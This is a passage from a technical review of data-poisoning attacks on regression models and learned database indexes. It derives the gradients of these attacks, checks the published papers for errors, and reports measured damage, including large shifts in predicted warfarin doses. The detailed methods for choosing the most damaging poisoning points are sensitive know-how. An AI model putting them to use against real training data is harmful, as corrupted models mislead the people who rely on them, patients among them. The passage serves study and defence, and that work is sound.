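A poisoning point in the corner does less damage than one at the best position, even though the corner is the farthest it can go. The numerator of the derivative can be written as $(y_c - wx_c) - wx_c$. The first term is the gap between the poisoning point and the fitted line. It measures the gain from moving the point farther from the origin, where it has more leverage and the same gap turns the line more. The second term measures the loss, because the line rises to the right and moving the point that way narrows the gap. At $x_c = 0.4$ the gain is 0.746 and the loss is 0.254. At $x_c = 0.747$ both are 0.5, and beyond that the loss is greater.

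The response involves no such trade-off. The derivative $dw/dy_c = x_c/(\sum x^2 + x_c^2)$ is positive for any positive $x_c$, so a higher response always makes the line steeper. The attacker should therefore move the response as far as the permitted range allows, upward if the poisoning point starts above the clean line and downward if it starts below.

Jagielski and colleagues observe that the most effective poisoning points lie near the corners of the permitted range, and use this in a faster statistical attack. In this example, a poisoning point at the corner $(1, 1)$ does about 85% of the maximum damage.

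### A simplified gradient with the wrong sign

Jagielski and colleagues offer a geometric explanation of their own. It begins with a useful fact about ordinary least squares. The errors of the clean model are uncorrelated with the features, so the MSE of any other linear model on the clean training data splits into two parts:

$$\text{MSE}(\theta) = \text{MSE}(\theta_0) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \left(f(x_i, \theta) - f(x_i, \theta_0)\right)^2$$

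Here $\theta_0$ stands for the clean model's parameters, $w_0$ and $b_0$. The attacker can't affect the first part, so maximising MSE on the training data is the same as maximising the average squared change in the model's predictions. The true responses matter only through $\theta_0$.

From this, Jagielski and colleagues derive short formulas for the gradient. Write $f$ for the poisoned model's prediction at $x_c$ and $f_0$ for the clean model's. The formula for the response is

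$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{W}}{\partial y_c} = \frac{2}{n}(f - f_0)$$

It has the right sign. If the poisoned line runs above the clean line at $x_c$, raising the response increases the damage. For the features, they give

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{W}}{\partial x_c} = \frac{2}{n}(f - f_0)(w_0 - 2w)$$

In the worked example, $f - f_0$ is $0.254 - 0.2 = 0.054$ and $w_0 - 2w$ is $0.5 - 1.271 = -0.771$. Their product is negative, so an attacker following this formula would move the point to the left. At $x_c = 0$, the point would no longer affect the slope.

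The appendix to the same paper has the formula before the last simplification. Written out, it is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{W}}{\partial x_c} = \frac{2}{n}\left[(f_0 - f)\,w + (f - y_c)(w_0 - w)\right]$$

The longer formula reduces to the short one if $y_c = f_0$, which means the poisoning point lies on the clean line, where an attacker doesn't want it. In the example, the longer formula gives $\frac{2}{5} \times 0.067 = 0.027$, which has the correct sign and is close to the true value of 0.025. It is slightly too large because the derivation cancels two different versions of $\Sigma$, one that covers only the clean data and one that should also include the poisoning point.

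The error probably didn't affect the experiments, because the paper's algorithm uses the full linear system. But it undermines the paper's account of where good poisoning points lie, which says the features should move away from the regression line and in the direction the line has already shifted. The worked example instead shows a balance between leverage and fit.

### Three design choices

The attacker still has to choose how to set the initial responses, whether to move the responses along with the features, and which clean data to measure the error on. With two options for each, there are eight versions of the attack. Jagielski and colleagues use one of them as a baseline, because it is closest to what Xiao and colleagues did with classifiers. It starts from $1-y$, moves only the features and measures error on the training data. They call the most damaging version for each model and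 dataset OptP. The datasets contain warfarin doses, interest rates on loans from the company Lending Club, and house prices:

| Model | Data | Initial response | What moves | Error measured on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge | Warfarin | rounded | features and response | training data |
| Ridge | Loans | rounded | features | validation data |
| Ridge | Houses | rounded | features and response | training data |
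| LASSO | Warfarin | rounded | features and response | training data |
| LASSO | Loans | rounded | features and response | validation data |
| LASSO | Houses | $1-y$ | features and response | validation data |

Rounding usually works better because $1-y$ barely changes a response near the middle of the range. In the worked example, a copy of the clean point $(1, 0.5)$ keeps its response of 0.5 under $1-y$. The copy stays on the clean line, so the gradient is zero and the attack doesn't move it.

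There is also a mathematical reason to prefer extreme responses against ordinary least squares and ridge regression. With the features held fixed, the trained parameters depend linearly on the responses, so the clean MSE is a convex quadratic function of the poisoning responses. Such a function reaches its maximum over the box of allowed responses at one of the corners. So for any set of poisoning features, some combination of zeros and ones does at least as much damage as any responses in between. Rounding gives the attacker a combination of zeros and ones, though not necessarily the most damaging one.

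If the responses start at 0 or 1, moving them may add little. The worked example shows this for the copy of $(0.4, 0.2)$:

| Initial response | Final clean MSE, moving only $x_c$ | Final clean MSE, moving $x_c$ and $y_c$ |
|---|---|---|
| $1-y = 0.8$ | 0.0061 | 0.0127 |
| rounded to 1 | 0.0127 | 0.0127 |

Jagielski and colleagues conclude that moving both features and response is most effective, but their detailed comparisons, which cover LASSO on the loan and house data, only weakly support this. At a 20% poisoning rate, with training error as the objective and the same initial responses, letting the response move changed the final MSE by less than 10% in either direction. Switching from training to validation error had a much larger effect in one case, multiplying the final MSE by seven on the house data when the attack started from $1-y$ and moved both features and response. The researchers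 think validation error helps mainly when the response can move too, but none of these runs used validation error and moved only the features, so the comparisons can't separate the two effects.

The house data may respond so strongly because it has only about 467 training examples for 275 columns, which makes error on the clean training houses a poor predictor of error on other houses.

The training objective also includes the victim's penalty term, $\lambda\,\Omega(w)$, so an attacker who maximises that objective can increase it by making the weights larger, even if the predictions get no worse. Costa and colleagues therefore leave the penalty out of the attacker's objective. They regard it as part of the victim's training procedure, not a measure of the attack's success.

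In *With Great Dispersion Comes Greater Resilience*, Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2020) changed the objective in another way, by having the attacker maximise the loss on the whole poisoned training set, including the poisoning points. They report that their attack produced a higher MSE than the 2018 attack for every model and dataset they tried, but they describe this as an effect on the training data. If that data includes the poisoning points, the comparison doesn't show that predictions for clean cases got worse.

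The worked example gives a reason to doubt this objective, because an attacker who followed it there would move the poisoning point the wrong way. With the response fixed at 1, the total squared error over all six points is 0.60 at $x_c = 0.4$ but 0.31 at the most damaging position, $x_c = 0.747$. The total is largest, at 1, when $x_c = 0$. There the poisoning point fits the line as badly as possible but has no effect on the slope, so the clean error is zero.

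### Why the result is only a local optimum

Gradient ascent stops wherever no small move increases the error. In the worked example, this can happen at two places. If the poisoning point starts above the clean line, it ends at $(0.747, 1)$ and the clean MSE is 0.0127. If it starts below the line, it ends at the corner $(1, 0)$, where the slope is 0.344 and the MSE is 0.0107. Gradient ascent can't move the point from the corner to the more damaging position, because the error would have to fall first as the point crossed the clean line, where it does no damage.

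The difficulty grows with the number of poisoning points. Each of the 117 points in the earlier experiment can push predictions up or down, giving about $10^{35}$ combinations, and points that push in opposite directions may partly cancel out. Moving one point at a time also misses improvements that require two points to move together. One remedy is to run the attack from several random starts and keep the most damaging result. Holistic AI's code has a setting for this but uses a single start by default.

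For ridge regression, Guedes-Ayala and colleagues replace the inner training problem with the equations that hold at its optimum, which leaves a single maximisation problem. This problem is hard because the equations multiply the features of each poisoning point by the weights and then by the features again. The attacker's choice determines both the features and the weights, so the set of allowed solutions isn't convex, and a local maximum may not be the global one. Gurobi, a commercial solver that can search for a global optimum, succeeded only in toy cases with one poisoning point and at most two numerical and two categorical features. With two or three points it made slow progress, and on datasets of the usual size it didn't get past the first stage.

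Other solvers find only a local optimum but can adjust many points at once. *Design of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression Using Bilevel Optimization* (2021) applies a commercial solver to the same kind of single problem, optimising the poisoning points either all together or in successive batches. Guedes-Ayala and colleagues report that this did more damage than gradient ascent in almost all cases.

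One weakness of the batch method is that it optimises each batch without regard to later batches. Guedes-Ayala and colleagues instead put all the poisoning points into the training set at the start, then improve one batch at a time. This raised the MSE by up to 8% on house prices but by less than 1% on the warfarin data, which has only three numerical features to optimise.

Categorical features also cause a problem for gradient methods. After one-hot encoding, a gradient step can produce a house that is 0.6 in one district and 0.3 in another. Guedes-Ayala and colleagues note that earlier attacks on regression treated such columns as ordinary numbers and rounded them afterwards, which can lose much of the calculated increase in error. Xiao and colleagues suggest using the gradient only as a guide when features are discrete. The attacker changes the features with the steepest gradients one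 at a time, tests each result and keeps the most damaging one.

Guedes-Ayala and colleagues use the model's weights to choose the categories. For each poisoning point, they build one version from the categories with the highest weights and another from those with the lowest. They keep whichever version puts the prediction farther from the point's response, if it increases the clean error, and then retrain. After going through all the points, they optimise the numerical features again. This procedure can change a house's district in one step, without passing through impossible mixtures of districts, but it too stops at a local optimum.

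## Measured damage to linear regression

Jagielski and colleagues tested their attacks on warfarin, loan and house-price datasets, and the damage varied widely. They limited each dataset to 1,400 records, about as many as the house-price data contains, and split it equally into training, validation and test sets. They added poisoning points at rates of 4%, 8%, 12%, 16% and 20%, and averaged the results over five runs. Since all responses lie between 0 and 1, an MSE of 0.01 means a typical error of about a tenth of the range.

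### What each design choice added

The most detailed results are for LASSO on two of the datasets. The first row of the table is the baseline. The last four columns give the MSE at two poisoning rates:

| Initial response | What moves | Error measured on | Loans, 12% | Loans, 20% | Houses, 12% | Houses, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1-y$ | features | training data | 0.026 | 0.027 | 0.034 | 0.054 |
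| rounded | features | training data | 0.028 | 0.033 | 0.08 | 0.172 |
| $1-y$ | features and response | training data | 0.026 | 0.029 | 0.04 | 0.052 |
| rounded | features and response | training data | 0.029 | 0.032 | 0.08 | 0.172 |
| rounded | features and response | validation data | 0.030 | 0.0376 | – | – |
| $1-y$ | features and response | validation data | – | – | 0.369 | 0.369 |

At a 20% poisoning rate, rounding the initial responses tripled the baseline's error on the house data but added only about 22% on the loan data. On the house data, letting the attack adjust the rounded responses made no difference, which suggests they stayed at 0 or 1.

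On the loan dataset, attacks that maximised error on validation data caused 17.5% more error than the same attacks maximising error on training data. For ridge regression on that dataset, the increase was 30.4%. The best attack in the ridge case changed only the features, so using validation error probably helps even when the attacker can't change the responses, contrary to what the researchers suggest.

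Jagielski and colleagues also ran the attacks on PDF malware data, where the responses are class labels. A flipped label is already 0 or 1, so rounding doesn't change it, and the new attack did about as much damage as the baseline. Its advantage on other data therefore seems to come mostly from being free to choose a numerical response.

The researchers compared results to find the best version of the attack for each model and dataset. A white-box attacker can do much the same, because they can train the victim's model themselves and test every version before attacking.

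### The headline factors

According to the paper's abstract, the new attack raised the MSE to 6.83 times that of the baseline. This figure comes from LASSO on the house dataset, where the MSEs were 0.369 and 0.054. The text attributes the result to rounded initial responses, but the results table lists it under $1-y$. On the loan dataset, the corresponding ratio is only 1.4.

An MSE of 0.369 means a typical error of 0.61, more than half the price range. A model that ignored every feature and always predicted 0.5 would do better. Its MSE could not exceed 0.25, because no response is more than 0.5 from the middle of the range. Anyone who tested the poisoned model on a few trustworthy sales would notice the large errors.

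The MSE was also 0.369 at poisoning rates of 12%, 16% and 20%. Perhaps extra poisoning points had stopped increasing the error, or perhaps the optimisation got stuck in the same way each time. Jagielski and colleagues don't explain why the value stayed the same.

They also report that poisoning raised the MSE to as much as 155.7 times the clean model's, but they don't name the model or dataset. The figure is most likely for LASSO on the house dataset. If so, the clean MSE was about 0.0024, and the attack increased the typical error from 5% of the price range to 61%. For ridge regression on the same dataset, the factor was 60.22.

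An attacker who has the necessary data needs little computing time. On four 32-core machines, the best attack on LASSO took 408 seconds for the house data and 160 seconds for the loan data. The researchers' faster statistical attack draws points from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of the training data, then moves their feature values to the ends of the permitted range. It generated the same number of points in about 0.1 seconds for the house data and 0.01 seconds for the loan data.

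The statistical attack usually did less damage than the best gradient attack. But against LASSO on the loan dataset it did 11% more, so the gradient attack must have stopped well short of the worst case.

### Changed warfarin doses

To show what a higher MSE could mean for patients, Jagielski and colleagues compared the warfarin doses that the models predicted before and after the attack. At a 20% poisoning rate, the changes were:

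| Share of patients | Minimum change, ridge | Minimum change, LASSO |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 31.5% | 37.2% |
| 75% | 87.5% | 93.5% |
| 50% | 151.0% | 139.3% |
| 25% | 274.2% | 224.1% |
| 10% | 459.6% | 358.9% |

Under LASSO, half of the patients had their predicted dose changed by at least 139%, and a tenth by at least 359%. Under ridge regression, a tenth had it changed by at least 460%. These figures are quantiles, but the paper's text wrongly describes 139% as an average change for half of the patients and 359% as a maximum.

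The median dose before the attack was 30 mg a week. An increase of 139% would take it to about 72 mg, with a serious risk of bleeding. A decrease of more than 100% would make the dose negative, which a linear model can predict but is medically impossible. The largest percentage changes probably occur in patients on low doses, because an extra 15.5 mg a week doubles the dose of a patient at the 10th percentile but adds only 30% for one at the 90th.

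At an 8% poisoning rate, the median change was still 75%. The average contributor to the warfarin data supplied 1.7% of the records, so reaching that rate would take nearly five of them. The lowest rate tested, 4%, would take more than two, so the experiments don't show what a single dishonest contributor could do.

### Why houses suffered more than loans

The house data has only 1.7 training records per column, compared with 2.8 for the warfarin data (167 columns) and 5.2 for the loan data (89 columns). Some house columns stand for rare categories, which may appear in only one or two training records, or in none. A few poisoning points can then largely determine the weight on such a column. This has little effect on predictions for the training houses but makes them much worse for any test house in that category. It would also explain the large gain from measuring error on validation data.

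Jagielski and colleagues emphasise a different cause, which is how well a linear model fits the clean data. The loan data is nonlinear, so the clean model's error was already high. The researchers suggest that poisoning points have less effect when the clean points are scattered far from the fitted plane.

Part of the difference comes from dividing by different clean MSEs. An attack that adds 0.02 multiplies a clean MSE of 0.002 by eleven but only doubles one of 0.02. That can't be the whole explanation, though, because the MSE on the loan data also rose less in absolute terms. Its highest value in the table, 0.0376, is about a tenth of the highest for the house data.

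The small samples also make these attacks look easier than they might be in practice. The full loan dataset has 887,383 records, so an attacker would have to add about 222,000 false loans to reach a 20% poisoning rate in a model trained on all of them. With so many clean records per column, the clean data would probably leave fewer weights barely constrained.

### Counting the poisoning points' own errors

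Three later papers changed the white-box attack, each in a way that leads the attacker to choose different points. Wen and colleagues changed what the attacker maximises. Their objective is

$$E = \left|\frac{L(D_{tr} \cup D_p)}{L(D_{tr})} - \frac{n+p}{n}\right|$$

where $L$ is essentially the sum of the squared errors, not their average. If the poisoning points resembled the clean ones, the total error would grow in proportion to the number of points, and $E$ would be close to zero. It rises as the poisoned training set becomes more scattered around the fitted line.

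Unlike the 2018 attack, Wen and colleagues' attack counts the poisoning points' own errors towards the attacker's score, which would mislead the attacker in the worked example. They describe the main difference as taking earlier poisoning points into account, but the 2018 attack already retrains the model on all the poisoning points, so each one influences the choice of the next.

At a 20% poisoning rate, Wen and colleagues report these MSEs for LASSO:

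| Data | 2018 attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| Houses | 0.085 | 0.10 |
| Loans | 0.062 | 0.094 |
| Warfarin | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Bicycle rentals | 0.049 | 0.15 |

The improvement is summarised as a factor of 1.3 for houses, 1.5 for loans, 1.2 for warfarin and 4.0 for bicycle rentals. Across all four linear methods, the ratio ranges from 1.1 for ridge regression on warfarin to 4.2 for ridge regression on bicycle rentals.

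These figures deserve little weight because they may include the poisoning points' own errors and don't match the 2018 results. Jagielski and colleagues reached 0.369 for LASSO on houses, more than three times what even the new attack achieved here. On loans, Wen and colleagues' version of the 2018 attack did more damage than the original paper reports.

The paper's tables also contain an error. All 24 values for ordinary least squares, ridge and LASSO at a 20% poisoning rate appear again in another table as results for LASSO alone at rates of 4%, 12% and 20%, so at least one table must have the wrong labels.

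### Poisoning a curve

*Closing the BIG-LID* (Weerasinghe, Abraham and colleagues, 2021) extended the attack to models that fit curves. Such a model transforms the features with basis functions, $\phi(x)$, and then fits a linear model to the results. With the basis functions $x$ and $x^2$, for example, it fits a parabola. The model is still linear in its weights, so ridge regression still has a single optimum and the implicit gradient still works.

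The attacker can only move the original features, however, so the gradient has to include the effect of each move on the transformed ones. If $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of $\phi$ at the poisoning point, the right-hand side of the linear system for the weights and bias becomes

$$-\frac{1}{N}\begin{bmatrix} \left(\phi(x_c)\,w^\top + r_c I\right)J \\ w^\top J \end{bmatrix}$$

The effect of a step now depends on where the point is. Moving $x$ by 0.01 changes $x^2$ by about 0.01 at $x = 0.5$, but by 0.018 at $x = 0.9$. (The published pseudocode subtracts the gradient instead of adding it, which would reduce the victim's error.)

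Weerasinghe and colleagues also restrict the attacker more tightly. Each poisoning point starts as a real training point, and each of its values can change by no more than a fixed amount. The attacker therefore can't turn a cheap house into the most expensive one in the data, and has to look for small changes that make the fitted curve less accurate.

At a 10% poisoning rate, the attack raised the MSE of ridge regression by 7.4% on household appliance energy data, 24.4% on house price data and 28.8%, a factor of about 1.3, on heart disease data. The lower poisoning rate may explain some of the difference from the 2018 results, but the limit on movement probably matters more.

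The researchers then varied the ridge penalty $\lambda$ from $10^{-5}$ to $10^4$ and found that the attack lost its effect as the penalty grew. They conclude that nonlinear models are easier to attack than linear ones, reasoning that a large penalty makes the model linear. The experiment is good evidence that a strong penalty makes a model harder to poison, but it doesn't separate that effect from the effect of nonlinearity, because a ridge penalty on all the weights shrinks the linear parts of the model as well as the nonlinear ones and eventually leaves a constant.

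### Changing one coefficient

An attacker may care more about how people interpret the model than about its predictions. Analysts often take a large weight to mean that a feature matters, and take the weight's sign as the direction of the effect. *Optimal Feature Manipulation Attacks Against Linear Regression* (Li, Lai and Cui, 2020) shows how to change one chosen weight with a single poisoning point.

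For ordinary least squares without a bias, they start from an exact formula for the weights after adding a point:

$$w = w_0 + \frac{A x_c\,(y_c - w_0 \cdot x_c)}{1 + x_c^\top A x_c}, \qquad A = \Big(\sum_i x_i x_i^\top\Big)^{-1}$$

The sum is over the clean points, and $w_0$ denotes the clean weights. In the earlier example of a line through the origin, the formula gives an increase of 0.136 in the slope of 0.5 when the point $(0.4, 1)$ is added, and retraining gives the same result. The formula holds wherever the added point is placed, while the implicit gradient describes only the effect of tiny moves.

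Li and colleagues limit the length of the vector that contains all the features and the response, rather than limiting each value separately. They call this limit the energy budget, $\eta$. The attacker has to divide it between changes to the features and to the response. In the example, with a budget of 1, the point that steepens the line most is about $(0.48, 0.87)$, which gives a slope of 0.626. When each value could separately go up to 1, the best point was $(0.747, 1)$. Li and colleagues show that the general problem reduces to finding an eigenvalue, so the attacker gets the global optimum without a search.

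One test of the attack used 536 daily records from the Istanbul Stock Exchange, with the returns of seven international indexes predicting the exchange's own. Adding one record, less than 0.2% of the training set, greatly changed the targeted weight. This record was much more effective than the best of 10,000 random points with the same budget. It might be easy to spot, though. If the returns are fractions, as is usual, the budget of 0.2 in one experiment allows a day on which all eight values moved by 7%, or one moved by 20%.

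The attack also changed other weights, which could reveal it, so Li and colleagues added a penalty for those changes. The penalised problem has no such simple solution, but a more elaborate method still found the global optimum in their tests. With a budget of 1, the attack reduced one weight to zero and left the others almost unchanged. Gradient descent did worse on this task when the budget rose above 0.7. A larger budget can't make the true optimum worse, so gradient descent got stuck in poor local optima.

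In a third version, the attacker adds a multiple of one fixed pattern to the features of each existing record. If the budget is at least the smallest singular value of the feature matrix, which measures how close the columns are to being redundant, the attacker can make the chosen weight as large as they like.

Stock indexes tend to move together, so an attacker could shift weight from one to another and change the apparent importance of both without raising the MSE much, because the predictions would stay nearly the same.

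### Later tests on the same data

In 2026, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues attacked ridge regression on the loan data, prepared as in the 2018 study, and on three other datasets. Their attacker can maximise error alone or accept less damage to make the poisoning points harder to detect. Without a defence, test error was highest when the attacker ignored detection and fell as the attacker put more weight on avoiding it.

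This supports the general finding that optimised points can do serious damage, but it doesn't replicate the 2018 experiments. The researchers estimated gradients by differentiating backwards through a limited number of training steps, and they divided the MSE by the average squared response. They also used Boston housing data, not the house-price dataset used for the factor of 6.83. Guedes-Ayala and colleagues used the original house-price dataset again in 2025, but they attacked ridge regression, whereas that factor is for LASSO.

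## Cases where the most damaging points can be computed exactly

Gradient ascent can stop at a local optimum, so it doesn't guarantee the most damaging attack. Attacks can be proved optimal for a few special problems, including the single-weight attack of Li and colleagues. For attacks that maximise MSE, the best-understood case is the learned index, a database structure that uses linear regression to find records.

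### A line that predicts positions

Suppose a database keeps its records in order of a numerical key, such as a customer number. A traditional index finds a record through a tree of comparisons. A learned index, which Kraska and colleagues proposed in 2018, instead predicts the key's rank, or position in the sorted order. The computer jumps to the predicted position and searches nearby, so a larger prediction error means a longer search.

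The simplest model is a line fitted by least squares, $f(x) = wx + b$, which predicts the rank of key $x$. Kornaropoulos, Ren and Tamassia (2020) first poisoned such models in *The Price of Tailoring the Index to Your Data*. Their attacker adds keys before the database builds the index.

This attacker chooses a key $x$ but not its rank $y$. Take the keys 1, 4, 8, 11 and 16, with ranks 1 to 5. If the attacker inserts the key 3, that key gets rank 2 and the four larger keys move up to ranks 3 to 6, so one poisoning key changes the responses of four clean ones. The attack of Jagielski and colleagues doesn't work here because it could produce a point with the largest key and rank 1, which can't exist.

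The attacker must also use whole numbers, avoid keys already in use, and stay between the smallest and largest clean keys so that the new ones don't stand out. That leaves a finite list of options, but the attacker needs to know every clean key to compare them. Kornaropoulos and colleagues assume the attacker has this knowledge, which also makes it possible to calculate $w$ and $b$ without access to the index itself.

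### The best single key

For $m$ keys with ranks $r$ from 1 to $m$, the MSE of the fitted line is

$$E = \mathrm{Var}(r) - \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x, r)^2}{\mathrm{Var}(x)}$$

The first term is the variance of the ranks, which always equals $(m^2-1)/12$. The second is the part of that variance that the line explains, so the attacker wants to make it small. (The 2020 paper prints the two variances the wrong way round.)

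In the example, the clean MSE is 0.016. Inserting 3 gives $\mathrm{Var}(r) = 2.917$, $\mathrm{Cov}(x,r) = 8.583$ and $\mathrm{Var}(x) = 26.47$, so the MSE rises to $2.917 - 2.783 = 0.134$, more than eight times the clean value. These are the results for all eleven free positions:

| Gap between clean keys | MSE after inserting each free key |
|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 2: 0.130, **3: 0.134** |
| 4 to 8 | 5: 0.110, 6: 0.085, 7: 0.093 |
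| 8 to 11 | 9: 0.093, 10: 0.085 |
| 11 to 16 | 12: 0.052, 13: 0.024, 14: 0.024, 15: 0.046 |

This MSE includes the poisoning key's own error, whereas most attacks on regression maximise the error on clean data alone. In this example, inserting 3 maximises both. The MSE over the five clean keys, measured against their new ranks, is then 0.156.

Kornaropoulos and colleagues conjectured that the most damaging position in any gap is next to a clean key, because the MSE formed a convex curve within every gap in their experiments. If they are right, the attacker needs to check at most two positions per gap, even if the gap contains billions of free numbers.

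The attacker can check every candidate poisoning key in one pass over the keys by keeping running totals of the keys, their squares, and each key times its rank. Moving the poisoning key from 5 to 7 leaves its rank at 3 and raises these totals by 2, 24 and 6. Moving it from 7 to 9 takes it past the clean key 8, so the two keys swap ranks and the last total rises by 7. Checking each candidate therefore takes only a few operations, however many keys the index holds.

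The paper's printed formula leaves out the swap, so it gives 6 instead of 7. These errors accumulate as the poisoning key passes more clean keys. In the example, an attacker who followed the printed formula would choose 12, which only about triples the MSE.

### Proof for one key

In *Mathematical Foundations of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression over Cumulative Distribution Functions*, Sato, Aumüller and Matsui (2026) proved that the best single poisoning key is next to a clean one, unless no insertion raises the MSE. The cumulative distribution function in the title is the curve of ranks against keys. As in the 2020 paper, they assume that the attacker knows every clean key.

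The proof treats the poisoning key $x_i$ as a continuous quantity and slides it across a gap. Its rank stays the same, and the slope of $E$ has the same sign as

$$g = \mathrm{Cov}(x,r)\,\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{Var}(x)}{\partial x_i} - 2\,\mathrm{Var}(x)\,\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{Cov}(x,r)}{\partial x_i}$$

The derivative of $g$ is a positive multiple of the covariance between the other keys and their ranks, which is positive because larger keys have higher ranks. So $g$ increases as the key moves right, and it can cross zero only once, from negative to positive. The MSE can therefore rise across the whole gap, fall across the whole gap, or fall and then rise, so its maximum is always at one end.

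Whether the curve is also convex, as Kornaropoulos and colleagues conjectured, remains unproved, but the attack doesn't depend on it.

### Several keys

Kornaropoulos and colleagues insert more keys greedily, by adding the best single key, treating it as part of the data, and repeating. The greedy method matched an exhaustive search on every dataset they tried, but they had no proof that it always would.

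The greedy method doesn't always find the most damaging set of keys. Sato and colleagues give a counterexample with the seven keys 2, 11, 13, 19, 32, 36 and 39. The greedy method inserts 12 and then 10, for an MSE of 0.560, while the best pair, 37 and 38, gives 0.602. As a first key, 12 is only about 0.2% better than 37, but choosing it rules out the better pair.

They also prove that in an optimal attack every poisoning key is next to a clean key or connected to one by an unbroken run of poisoning keys. This makes exhaustive search possible for small indexes. With 50 clean keys and five poisoning keys, it leaves at most 88 million combinations to check, compared with about six trillion otherwise if the keys lie between 0 and 1,000. In 3,000 tests with 50 clean keys and up to five poisoning keys, the greedy attack always achieved at least 93% of the maximum MSE.

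The best attacks usually placed one block of poisoning keys at each end of the range and one in the middle, or used only some of these blocks. A search limited to such arrangements found the optimum in all 3,000 tests, although Sato and colleagues constructed rare cases where it fails. With 1,000 clean keys, the attacks it found produced up to 1.16 times the greedy attack's MSE. A faster version came within 0.004% of the full search but took about 20 times as long as the greedy attack.

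### Damage to whole indexes

Both papers count poisoning keys per 100 clean keys. With up to 15 per 100, the greedy attack raised the MSE of a single regression line by up to 100 times when the clean keys were evenly spread, but by up to eight times when they followed a bell curve. Evenly spread keys lie almost on a straight line when plotted against their ranks, so the increase is measured relative to a very small clean MSE.

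Practical learned indexes combine many linear models. In the design that Kornaropoulos and colleagues attacked, a neural network sends each query to one of these models, each of which covers an equal share of the keys. They did not target the network, and they assumed that it always picks the right model.

The attacker then has to decide how many poisoning keys each line should get. They begin with equal shares and use the greedy method within each line. Next, they try moving one poisoning key to a neighbouring line and one clean key back in exchange, and they keep making the exchange that most increases the average MSE. No line may receive more than two or three times the average share, so that none looks too suspicious. The largest increases were:

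| Clean keys | MSE of the whole index | MSE of the worst-hit line |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, evenly spread | 150 times | 1,000 times |
| Synthetic, heavily skewed (log-normal) | 300 times | 3,000 times |
| Salaries of Miami-Dade County employees | 24 times | 70 times |

The paper's abstract gives a 3,000-fold increase for the whole index as well, but the experiments show a 300-fold increase. The researchers think the increase is smaller on the salary data partly because it has only 5,300 keys, far fewer than the synthetic sets.

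Searches slow down much less than these multiples suggest. Sato and colleagues timed searches with a single line over 1,000 clean keys and found that 20 poisoning keys per 100 made them at most 1.6 times slower, while randomly chosen keys barely slowed them. Their search doubles its step until it passes the right position, so a prediction that is ten times further off adds only a few steps.

The design of the index may matter too. *Poisoning Learned Index Structures* (2026) reports that an earlier evaluation, which used fairly small, synthetic datasets, found that several indexes were not very sensitive to some poisoning strategies. One of these was ALEX, which accepts new keys while running.

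### A ceiling on the damage

Exhaustive search is impractical for a thousand keys, so Sato and colleagues calculate an upper bound on the damage any attack can do. They obtain it by making the attacker's task easier in two ways.

The first step is to relax the problem by letting poisoning keys repeat and coincide with clean keys. Every attack that was possible before is still possible, so the maximum MSE can't fall. In this relaxed problem, the best poisoning keys all coincide with clean ones, and using every available poisoning key is always optimal.

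They also make the victim choose the slope $w$ before the attacker moves. The victim can adjust only $b$ afterwards. Committing early can't help the victim, so for a set $P$ of poisoning keys

$$\max_{P}\ \min_{w,\,b}\ \text{MSE} \ \le\ \min_{w}\ \max_{P}\ \min_{b}\ \text{MSE}$$

For a fixed slope $w$, the attacker does the most damage either by putting all the poisoning keys on one clean key or by dividing them between the smallest and largest clean keys. With $n$ clean keys and $p$ poisoning keys, this leaves only about $n + p$ attacks to check. The MSE under each attack is a parabola in $w$, and the highest parabola at each slope gives the worst-case MSE for that slope. The minimum of this worst case over all slopes is an upper bound on the MSE the attacker can cause. The fastest versions of this calculation took at most 0.003 seconds.

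In the five-key example, the ceiling is 0.164 and the true maximum is 0.134. Most of the difference comes from allowing repeats, since a second copy of key 4 would give an MSE of 0.163. Repeats matter less when keys are far apart, as they usually are in real data.

With 1,000 clean keys from six synthetic and real sources, the ceiling on any attack's MSE was on average 1.03 times the greedy attack's MSE and never more than 1.25 times, so no attack could have beaten the greedy one by more than 25% in those tests. With some other numbers of keys, the greedy attack reached as little as 64% of the ceiling, though the average stayed above 91%. Part of that gap exists because the ceiling was higher than the true maximum, by up to 9% in the small cases.

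### Global search in ordinary regression

These proofs rely on having a single feature and responses determined by the sorted order. In ordinary regression, an attacker who wants a guarantee that no other attack does more damage needs a global solver. The solver divides the possible values into regions and calculates an upper bound on the damage in each. It discards any region whose bound is below the damage from the best attack found so far. This requires finite limits on every variable, including the victim's weights.

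Guedes-Ayala and colleagues derived limits on the weights in ridge regression from the singular values of the clean feature matrix, but their formula isn't valid in general. The proof uses the smallest singular value, although the theorem calls it the largest. The smallest singular value is zero whenever the data contains two fully one-hot encoded features, and the formula would then force every weight to be zero. A solver that relied on the formula could discard the true optimum, so it isn't safe to use it to certify that an attack is optimal.

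Since the solver finished only toy problems, Guedes-Ayala and colleagues measured the gains from their local method instead. They trained on 300 clean records and compared it with the attack from *Design of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression Using Bilevel Optimization*, which usually beats gradient ascent. With all features included, the gains in MSE over that attack were:

| Data | Clean training data | Test data |
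|---|---|---|
| Houses | 5–9% | 4–6% |
| Warfarin | 1–4% | 1–4% |

With a weaker ridge penalty ($\lambda = 0.1$), the gain on the training houses grew to between 22% and 36%. The earlier attack was therefore sometimes well short of the worst case. Nobody knows how far the new attack is from it.

Costa and colleagues made more progress on upper bounds on the damage an attack can do, though for logistic regression, where the attacker maximises logistic loss instead of MSE. They reformulated the problem so that its only nonconvex parts are products of two bounded variables. They used eight datasets with up to 4,601 records and 57 features, and trained on 30% of each. None of their 128 one-hour runs proved an attack optimal, but the new formulation gave upper bounds between 4% and 78% above the best attack found, compared with up to 227% for the direct formulation. The tightest bound was for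 stock-market data, on which even the clean model did little better than guessing.

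## Differentiating through the training of a neural network

The implicit gradient suits ridge regression, whose training ends at a single optimum that a computer can find almost exactly. Training a neural network rarely ends at such a point. In 2017, Muñoz-González and colleagues therefore dropped the optimality condition for networks and differentiated through the training steps instead, from the last back to the first.

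### Why the implicit gradient breaks down

Developers usually stop training a network after a set number of steps, or once the error on held-out data stops falling. The gradient of the training loss is not zero at that point, so the formula describes a model that the victim never trained. Convex models have a milder version of this problem, because a loose stopping rule makes the calculated gradient imprecise.

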